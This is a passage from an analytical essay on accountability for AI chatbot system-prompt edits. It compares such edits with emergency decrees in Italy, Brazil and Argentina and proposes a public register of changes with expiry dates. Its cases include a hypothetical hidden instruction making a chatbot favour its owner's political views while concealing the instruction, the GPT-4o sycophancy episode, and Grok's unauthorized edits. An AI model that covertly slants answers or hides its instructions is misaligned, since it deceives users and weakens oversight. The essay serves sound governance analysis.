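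Few prompt edits come near that threshold. Adding a paragraph to a model's prompt would probably not count as "substantially modifying" the model, since the weights stay the same. The law could still apply indirectly. For example, a company's framework might describe a system prompt that helps prevent the model from assisting with biological weapons, and an employee might delete the relevant passage. If the company goes on claiming that it follows its framework, it could be liable for a materially false statement, though not for the edit itself, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

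As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the California law and shares its focus on extreme harm. Neither law would cover the flattery, political slant or poor coding that the prompt edits in this history caused or were meant to correct.

### One hidden line under each rule

To see how these rules would work together, suppose the owner of a chatbot company has this line added to the system prompt: "On taxes, immigration and AI regulation, present the owner's position as the most reasonable one. Do not mention this instruction."

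In ChatGPT, the line would break the promise on objectivity, and OpenAI could not plausibly call it unintentional. It would also break the transparency promise if OpenAI kept quiet about it. According to Infobae, the new edition lets users and developers explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular perspective. Infobae does not list OpenAI among those who may. An outside developer who put the same line in an app built on OpenAI's models would break neither promise. The red lines that cover every deployment would still apply, and they include a refusal to let OpenAI's models be used for manipulation at scale, so OpenAI might have grounds to act against a popular app that concealed its purpose.

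| Where the line appears | Rules it would break | Who could find out | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's promises on objectivity and transparency, and probably on customization | Staff; users who extract the prompt or test the answers | Public criticism; possibly a case for deceiving consumers |
| An outside developer's app on OpenAI's models | Possibly the red line against manipulation | The developer's staff; OpenAI, if it investigates | OpenAI could cut off the developer |
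| The Claude app | Anthropic's constitution | Readers of the prompt log, if Anthropic records the edit | Public criticism; possibly a case for deceiving consumers |
| Grok | No published company rule on opinions | The AI Office, if the line is in a Model Report; users who test the answers | A demand for changes or a fine, if it violates the AI Act |
| A chatbot sold to a US agency | The neutrality principle in the contract | The agency, if it asks for the prompt or tests the product | Loss of the contract and removal costs |

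The table assumes that each rule works as written. Anthropic's log might omit the line, as it omits some other added text. The AI Office might have received an earlier version of Grok's prompt. An agency might have accepted the vendor's evaluations instead of the prompt itself.

The "possible case for deceiving consumers" refers to general law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers in ways that matter to their choices, and a specific public promise is easier to use in such a case than a vague one. OpenAI's pledge never to compromise objectivity through system messages is fairly specific. A company that promises nothing about its prompts has less to fear from this kind of case, which gives companies an awkward incentive not to make such promises.

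Users might find the line by testing ChatGPT, and the Model Spec would help them decide what counts as a violation. In an example from the October 2026 edition, quoted by thezvi, a user who has said they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer reports what supporters and critics each think, while the bad one adopts one side's account without saying so. An auditor could ask similar questions from accounts with no political history. If the answers on taxes consistently took the owner's side while answers on other subjects stayed balanced, the auditor would have strong evidence of a slant.

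This alone would not prove a prompt edit. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside evaluation of how well models follow their developers' published rules, reports significant gaps despite the developers' promises. A slant could be one of these gaps, left over from training. Testing the model through OpenAI's developer interface would help separate the causes. A slant that appeared only in ChatGPT would point to the prompt or some other part of the product, while one that also appeared through the developer interface would point to the weights.

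The model might also object to the line. Thezvi reports that, under a new section of the October 2026 edition, GPT should support human oversight and flag both disagreements with decisions and evidence that oversight has been compromised. OpenAI also applies parts of its guidance on judging what people really want to its own instructions. But a model can't easily alert anyone outside the conversation, and here it has been ordered not to mention the line to the user. OpenAI also has rules on keeping system messages confidential, which it clarified in September 2025. Even a model that followed the new section might mention its concern only where OpenAI's staff would see it.

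Employees would be in the best position to find out, because they can read the prompt and its history. California's frontier law protects certain staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, so it would not cover a report about a slanted answer on taxes. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of some law. An employee who found the line in ChatGPT's prompt could argue that it deceived consumers, because OpenAI had promised not to write it. An employee of a company that had made no such promise would have a weaker case for protection.

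## Emergency decrees as a comparison

Companies write most of the limits on prompt edits themselves, and they can still change a chatbot overnight. Governments face a similar tension when they need a rule before parliament can pass one. Many constitutions therefore let the executive issue emergency decrees alone. These have the force of law at once but usually need the legislature's approval later. A prompt edit can look like such a decree because it takes effect within hours while the specification stays the same. Anthropic also calls its specification a constitution.

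Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between emergency decrees and AI behavior changes made without revising the published specification. But lawyers have spent decades working out how to let an executive act quickly without letting it rule alone, and some of their rules are specific enough to apply to system prompt edits.

### What a decree can replace

Article 77 of the Italian constitution normally requires the government to get parliament's permission before issuing decrees with the force of ordinary law. In "extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency", however, the government may adopt provisional measures on its own responsibility, according to *The Constitution of the Republic of Italy*, an English translation from the Italian president's office (the Quirinale). The government must submit these measures to both Houses of parliament the same day. If the Houses have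 been dissolved, they must meet within five days.

Parliament then has 60 days from publication to turn the decree into a statute. If it doesn't, the decree is treated as though it had never been in force. People may have relied on it in the meantime, so Parliament can pass a law to settle the consequences.

The decree has the force of an ordinary law, which a majority in parliament can pass or repeal, but it can't amend the constitution. In Brazil, which has a similar system, an amendment needs three-fifths of the members of each House in two rounds of voting. The Chamber of Deputies' *Constitution of the Federative Republic of Brazil* bars all amendments during a state of siege, when the president gains powers to deal with the gravest emergencies.

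An emergency decree can displace a statute until parliament decides, but it cannot override a constitution. Describing prompt edits as decrees that bypass constitutional amendment mixes up these two levels of law. The comparison works better if a specification is like a statute. If it is like a constitution, an edit that contradicted it would be invalid. Anthropic takes roughly this position, since its constitution prevails over any system prompt.

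The root rules in OpenAI's Model Spec resemble a constitution, and its user-level defaults, such as the one on objectivity, resemble statutes that a system message can override. In ChatGPT, the system message edit most like an emergency decree would be one that overrode such a default while OpenAI left the published text unchanged.

### Italy's reissued decrees

For years, Italian governments got around the 60-day limit by reissuing decrees when they lapsed. The Constitutional Court ruled against this practice in *Sentenza 360/1996*. The case began with a woman on trial in Macerata for transporting and storing other people's special waste without a permit. A decree exempted some offences of this kind from punishment. The government had first issued the exemption in January 1994 and had kept it in force through an unbroken series of decrees, none of which parliament had approved.

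The state's lawyers argued that the court could not review the decrees because they had lapsed. The court applied the challenge to the identical clause in the newest decree, dated September 6, 1996, and struck that clause down.

The court reasoned that reissuing a decree postpones a limit that the constitution treats as absolute. Reissuing also makes the urgency permanent, since each new decree relies on the reasons given for the first. It weakens the penalty for missing the deadline too, because people come to expect parliament to eventually legalize the whole series. The court added that nobody could know how long such rules would last, which was especially serious in criminal cases.

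The government can still issue another decree on the same subject if the content is substantially different or if new and extraordinary reasons for urgency arise. Parliament's failure to act on the first decree is not such a reason. Converting a reissued decree into law removes the flaw, because the Houses have then adopted the content as their own.

The judgment ended the reissues, but governments still relied heavily on decrees. *Tendenze recenti della decretazione d'urgenza in Italia* (Simoncini, 2006) treats the decree as having become an "ordinary" instrument of government. The court still has to check whether the urgency is real. *Una sentenza necessaria* (Fabrizzi, 2024) discusses a 2024 judgment on a 2023 decree, one clause of which manifestly lacked the required urgency.

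### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil's 1988 constitution adopted the Italian idea and gave Congress only 30 days to approve what it called provisional measures. *From Logrolling to Logjam* (Pereira, Power and Rennó 2006) reports that presidents decided for themselves what counted as urgent, accepted few limits on subject matter, and reissued measures that Congress had not considered in time. The Supreme Court allowed reissuing as long as Congress had not specifically rejected the measure.

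By September 2001, presidents had issued 619 original measures and reissued them 5,491 times, according to the table in the paper. The paper's text gives a much lower total of 2,230. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, reports a total of 6,110, or slightly more than one measure a day, which matches the table.

Congress then passed Amendment 32. A measure now lasts 60 days and can be extended once for another 60. If it lapses or Congress rejects it, the president can't reissue it in the same legislative session. If Congress hasn't examined it within 45 days, it goes to the top of the agenda and blocks other legislation in whichever House has it. Each House must also decide whether the measure meets the constitutional requirements before debating its merits.

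The amendment excluded many subjects, including political parties, electoral law, criminal law, the organization of the courts, most budget matters, and the seizure of people's savings. Pereira and colleagues connect the last exclusion with the 1990 economic plan under which President Fernando Collor seized bank accounts.

The reform ended unlimited reissues, but presidents issued more new measures. *Emenda pior que o soneto* (Almeia 2011) gives an average of 38 a year from 1995 to 2000 and 65 a year from 2002 to 2007. The comparison may overstate the change, because a president who could reissue old measures had less need to start new ones.

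Measures already in force when the amendment took effect stayed in force until Congress voted on them or a later measure revoked them. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso rushed to sign measures before the deadline, with 58 in August 2001 and 14 more in the first ten days of September.

Section 99(3) of Argentina's constitution, available in English as the Argentine Library of Congress' *Constitucion Nacional Argentina*, bars the president from issuing provisions of a legislative nature and makes any such provision void. The exception applies only when exceptional circumstances make the ordinary legislative procedure impossible, which is a stricter standard than urgency. It never covers criminal law, taxation, elections or political parties.

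All the ministers must agree to and sign the decree. The chief of the cabinet then has ten days to bring it in person to a committee of both Houses, which has another ten days to report. Under Section 82, Congress can't approve anything by silence. But the constitution sets no date on which an unapproved decree lapses, so the decree can remain in force while Congress does nothing.

### Emergency powers in theory

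In a 2004 typology of emergency powers, John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino distinguish two models. In the constitutional model, the constitution itself gives someone special powers in a crisis. In the legislative model, parliament temporarily delegates such powers through an ordinary statute. They found the legislative model to be the usual practice in established democracies. In both models, the powers are meant to restore the normal order, not replace it.

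An early example of emergency powers is the Roman dictatorship. The consuls, on the Senate's advice, appointed a dictator for at most six months. The dictator therefore did not decide whether there was an emergency.

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) addresses the prospect that, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, each new attack on the United States would bring more repressive laws. According to *The Constitution in Times of Emergency* (2004), an editor's note in the *Yale Law Journal*, Ackerman proposed that after an attack the president would ask Congress to authorize a declaration of emergency, and would have to return at fixed intervals for approval by ever larger majorities.

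Under the schedule Ackerman explained in The American Prospect, the president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of both Houses could then extend the powers for two months. The next extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. He said he had no stake in the exact numbers. Unlike in Italy and Brazil, keeping the powers becomes harder over time, so a small minority can eventually end them.

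Tribe and Gudridge (2004) answered Ackerman in the same journal with *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. They distrusted both talk of leaving the Constitution behind in emergencies and talk of protecting it by moving emergencies outside its ordinary rules. Brazil's experience partly supports their concern, because once an official procedure for exceptions exists, the executive may use it for ordinary business.

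### Six tests

These texts suggest six tests for a prompt edit:

- **Real urgency.** The ordinary route would have been too slow to prevent harm.
- **Competent author.** Someone with the power to make the edit made it, and is responsible for it.
- **Publication.** The people it affects can read it.
- **Expiry.** It ends on a known date unless someone acts.
- **Ratification.** The body that normally makes such rules approves it or lets it lapse.
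- **Protected subjects.** It stays out of areas that are closed to emergency measures.

The last test has to be adapted for chatbots. Brazil and Argentina exclude criminal law, elections and political parties from emergency decrees, and Italy requires the ordinary procedure for bills on constitutional and electoral matters. Rules on elections and parties determine who holds power and how voters can remove them. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents are probably political questions and the model's statements about its maker.

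The table applies the tests to the Grok edits of May and July 2025, OpenAI's edit during the flattery episode, and the word limits in Claude Code.

| Test | Grok, May 14, 2025 | Grok, published lines of July 2025 | Grok, retired lines of July 7, 2025 | ChatGPT, April 27, 2025 | Claude Code, April 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real urgency | None known | No | No; nobody decided to use them | Yes; the rollback had not started | No; Anthropic had tested the line for weeks |
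| Competent author | No, according to xAI | Apparently, though the approver is unknown | Nobody approved their return, according to xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | Never | Yes | In part, days later | Announced, but the wording came from leaks | After removal |
| Expiry | No date; gone within hours | No date; one line removed, then back in similar form | No date; gone after 16 hours | No date; the new wording apparently outlived the rollback | No date; gone after four days |
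| Ratification | None; xAI disowned it | None; xAI had no specification to revise | None; xAI disowned them | Not needed; the Model Spec already had the rule | None; Anthropic withdrew it |
| Protected subjects | Entered one | Entered one | Clear in wording, but not in effect | Clear | Clear |

None of the edits had an expiry date, whereas an Italian decree lapses if no one acts on it. Companies removed several of the edits quickly, but only because something had gone wrong and someone had noticed.

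### How the cases differ

OpenAI's edit comes closest to a proper emergency measure, because the harm was real, the rollback would take time, and the company had the authority to act. The edit was also conservative in Ferejohn and Pasquino's sense, since it moved the model back toward the Model Spec.

For the same reason, OpenAI's edit was not really legislation. It enforced an existing rule, whereas a decree makes a new one. Argentina's constitution covers enforcement separately in Section 99(2), under which the president issues the instructions needed to enforce the laws "without altering their spirit". Corrective edits fit this provision better than any of the rules on decrees. OpenAI's edit is therefore a poor example of an emergency decree, even though it is the best example of an emergency measure among the five.

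The May edit to Grok resembles an official acting without legal authority. If a clerk slipped an invented decree into the official gazette, parliament would not have 60 days to ratify it, because there would be no decree. xAI treated the edit as invalid when it called the change unauthorized and restored the previous prompt. The remedy for this kind of edit is control over who can change the prompt, which xAI promised afterwards. An expiry date would not help, since a person who evades review can also leave out the date.

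The published July lines most closely resemble government by decree in the critical sense. xAI wrote a contested political judgment into the prompt when there was no emergency and no standing document it would have had to revise. It then removed one line and soon added a similar one.

The Italian judgment would permit xAI to restore the line only if the new version was substantially different or responded to a new emergency. The new line asked for "empirical evidence", but the old one had already required claims to be well substantiated, so the difference was small. xAI could reasonably explain restoring the line by saying that it had removed it as a precaution and later concluded that other lines had caused the antisemitic posts.

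Nobody decided to bring back the retired lines. It was as if a printing error had put repealed laws back into the statute book. The Claude Code line was added through the ordinary process by people entitled to add it, and it failed because the tests were too narrow. Calling it an emergency decree would obscure the cause of the failure.

The rule that a lapsed decree was never valid has no counterpart for these edits, because nobody can withdraw an answer that people have already read. A closer comparison is the Italian parliament's power to settle the consequences of a lapsed decree. A company could do something similar by telling users which answers were affected and between which dates.

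### Objections to the comparison

An emergency decree in a constitutional system moves power from one institution to another, but at an AI company the same institution writes both the specification and the system prompt. OpenAI, for example, can revise any section of the Model Spec it dislikes, and no parliament can object. On this view, a prompt edit can't usurp anyone's power, because the company already holds all of it.

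This objection is strong against the constitutional language but weaker against the tests. Different people inside a company may decide on prompt edits and specification changes, so the company can edit the prompt without involving colleagues who would have objected to the same sentence in the specification. If the prompt is private, the public can't object either. The company has the same power in both cases, but editing the prompt can remove two chances for someone to stop it or complain.

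The objection that a company has no legislature is harder to answer. Parliament's vote on a decree forces a decision by a set date, makes the government defend the measure in public, and gives the decision to people whom voters can remove. A company can copy the deadline and, if it chooses, the public defense, but it can't copy the election. When OpenAI's staff approve OpenAI's edit, they are like a head office approving a branch manager's decision, and calling this ratification would imply a legitimacy that the procedure doesn't have.

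Outsiders could take over part of the role. The European AI Office, for example, could in principle ask about an edit to a system prompt it had received. But it reviews safety risks under the AI Act, and it does not represent ChatGPT's users or vote on the chatbot's manner.

The specifications also permit system messages. These are a normal way of running a chatbot, unlike decrees, which are an exception to the normal way of making law. When a company uses a system message to shorten replies on phones, it is exercising a power described in its own specification, so the rules on decrees offer no further guidance.

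### Delegated legislation

That last objection suggests that delegated legislation is a better comparison for most edits. Parliaments routinely let governments fill in the details of a law, and constitutions limit this delegation. Article 76 of Italy's constitution requires parliament to set guiding principles and criteria, and allows delegation only for a limited time and on clearly defined matters. In Argentina, Congress may delegate only matters of administration or public emergency, for a fixed term. In Brazil, the president must ask Congress for the power, and the resolution granting it must specify its content and terms.

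The Model Spec meets some of these conditions. Its red-line principles and its ranking of instructions serve as guiding principles for anyone who writes ChatGPT's system prompt. The matters that system prompts may address are only loosely defined, since OpenAI may use system messages for almost anything below the root rules, and the power has no time limit. Still, the arrangement looks much more like a standing delegation than a state of emergency.

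Delegation also gives a clearer answer when an edit goes too far. A rule that exceeds a government's delegated power is invalid, even in an emergency. On this view, the hidden headphone advertisement would be invalid because OpenAI's promise on objectivity limits what the prompt's authors may write.

The three kinds of prompt edit therefore correspond to different legal forms. Edits on matters the specification leaves open resemble delegated legislation. Corrections resemble the instructions a president issues to enforce existing laws. Only an edit that contradicts the specification, and that the company would defend as urgent, resembles an emergency decree. None of the five cases involves such an edit, though xAI's July lines come closest.

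Delegated legislation is also an imperfect comparison. In law, one body delegates power to another and can take it back, but OpenAI delegates to itself. The comparison doesn't work for xAI, because a delegated rule needs a law above it, and Grok's prompt was the highest text about its opinions that the public could read.

### The good cause exception

American administrative law avoids several of these problems because the same body makes both the normal rule and the exception. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and considers them before adopting the final text. It may skip these steps if it finds for good cause that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include this finding and a brief statement of its reasons in the rule, and a court can later reject them.

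An agency in this position resembles a company more than an Italian government does. No legislature has to ratify the rule. The three grounds also match the reasons companies have for editing prompts quietly:

| Ground for skipping the procedure | What it means for an agency | A comparable prompt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Impracticable | Waiting for comments would cause harm | OpenAI's edit against flattery |
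| Unnecessary | The rule is minor and the public is unlikely to care | A shorter reply limit in a phone app |
| Contrary to the public interest | Advance notice would defeat the purpose | A line that closes a loophole which attackers could use until it takes effect |

The second ground is the risky one, because whoever makes the edit judges whether it is minor, and OpenAI misjudged this with the GPT-4o update. An agency may also be tempted to call a rule minor, but a business harmed by the rule can sue and force the agency to defend its reasons. A programmer who gets worse code because of a hidden line in the system prompt has no such procedure, and may not know that the line exists.

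The exception also makes sense only where there is a public procedure to depart from. No AI company has to invite comments before it changes its specification, so a company that skipped that step would break no rule. And a rule issued for good cause can stay in force indefinitely unless the agency chooses to reopen it. The most useful part of the exception is the duty to give a reason at the time, and the rules on decrees add a deadline, which the exception lacks.

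### One edit under borrowed rules

A company could combine the two. When it edited a prompt, it would enter the change in a public register with a reason and an expiry date. Before that date, it would either write the rule into its specification or remove the line from the prompt. The entry below shows what OpenAI could have published on the night of April 27, 2025. The facts in it emerged within days of the edit, the expiry date follows Italy's 60-day limit, and the tests are hypothetical.

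| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and model | ChatGPT with GPT-4o |
| In force from | Late on April 27, 2025 |
| Change | Full old and new wording of the passage on tone |
| Approved by | The job title of the person responsible |
| Reason | Since the latest update, the model flatters users |
| Why the normal remedy is too slow | Restoring the previous model will take about a day |
| Relation to the specification | Corrects behavior that the Model Spec already forbids |
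| Tests | Rate of flattering replies with the old and new wording; rate of cold replies with each |
| Expires | June 26, 2025 |

The choice between revising the specification and removing the edit does not quite fit this case, because the Model Spec already contained the rule and OpenAI would have had nothing to revise on June 26. It could have removed the line after showing that the restored model behaved well without it, or renewed the line and explained why the model still needed it. The restored model was still sycophantic, so to renew the line honestly, OpenAI would have had to tell the public about a problem that lasted until August. For a correction, the deadline mainly forces a company to report whether it has fixed the fault in the weights.

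Anthropic's two sentences about video games, which users found in Claude Code around October 27, 2026, are a better example of a new rule. If they took effect that day, Anthropic would have until December 26 to put the restriction into a published document or withdraw it. The company's usage policy would suit a rule about recreating games better than its constitution, which is mostly about character. The system would therefore also have to accept published rules that rank below the specification.

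A 60-day limit may be too short for edits made between editions of a specification. OpenAI's editions of August 18 and October 29, 2026 were 72 days apart, so an edit made the day after the August edition would have expired before the next one appeared. Brazil's single extension, to 120 days in all, would have been long enough. Under a schedule like Ackerman's, the team that owns the prompt could approve the first renewal after that, but any later one would need approval, perhaps unanimous, from the broad group that approves the specification.

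The expiry date should apply only to edits that add a restriction, correct a fault or touch a protected subject. Other edits, such as a change to the length of replies, could go in the register without a vote two months later. Someone would have to sort the edits, and could sort them wrongly. The Claude Code word limits would probably have counted as style, so they would have had a register entry but no expiry date.

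Brazil's experience also suggests some precautions. The company would have to put the lines already in its prompt on the same schedule, or it would have a strong incentive to add dozens more before the rule took effect. It would also need to ban removing a line and restoring it soon after in slightly different words. It should be careful about copying the 45-day rule that blocks other business, because a stalled argument about tone could then delay an urgent safety fix.

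Companies might also move changes into training, where outsiders can't read them and no deadline applies, much as Brazil's presidents turned to new measures once they could no longer reissue old ones. Retraining is slower than editing a prompt, so companies would still make emergency changes through prompts, but they could use training for the deliberate policy changes that most need scrutiny. A register would therefore also have to list new model versions and the behavior each was meant to change.

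A company that adopted such a system would still be enforcing it against itself. The Italian court could act because a local judge hearing a defendant's case referred the question to it. A register would give outsiders less power than that, but they could count how often a company renewed its temporary prompt lines.
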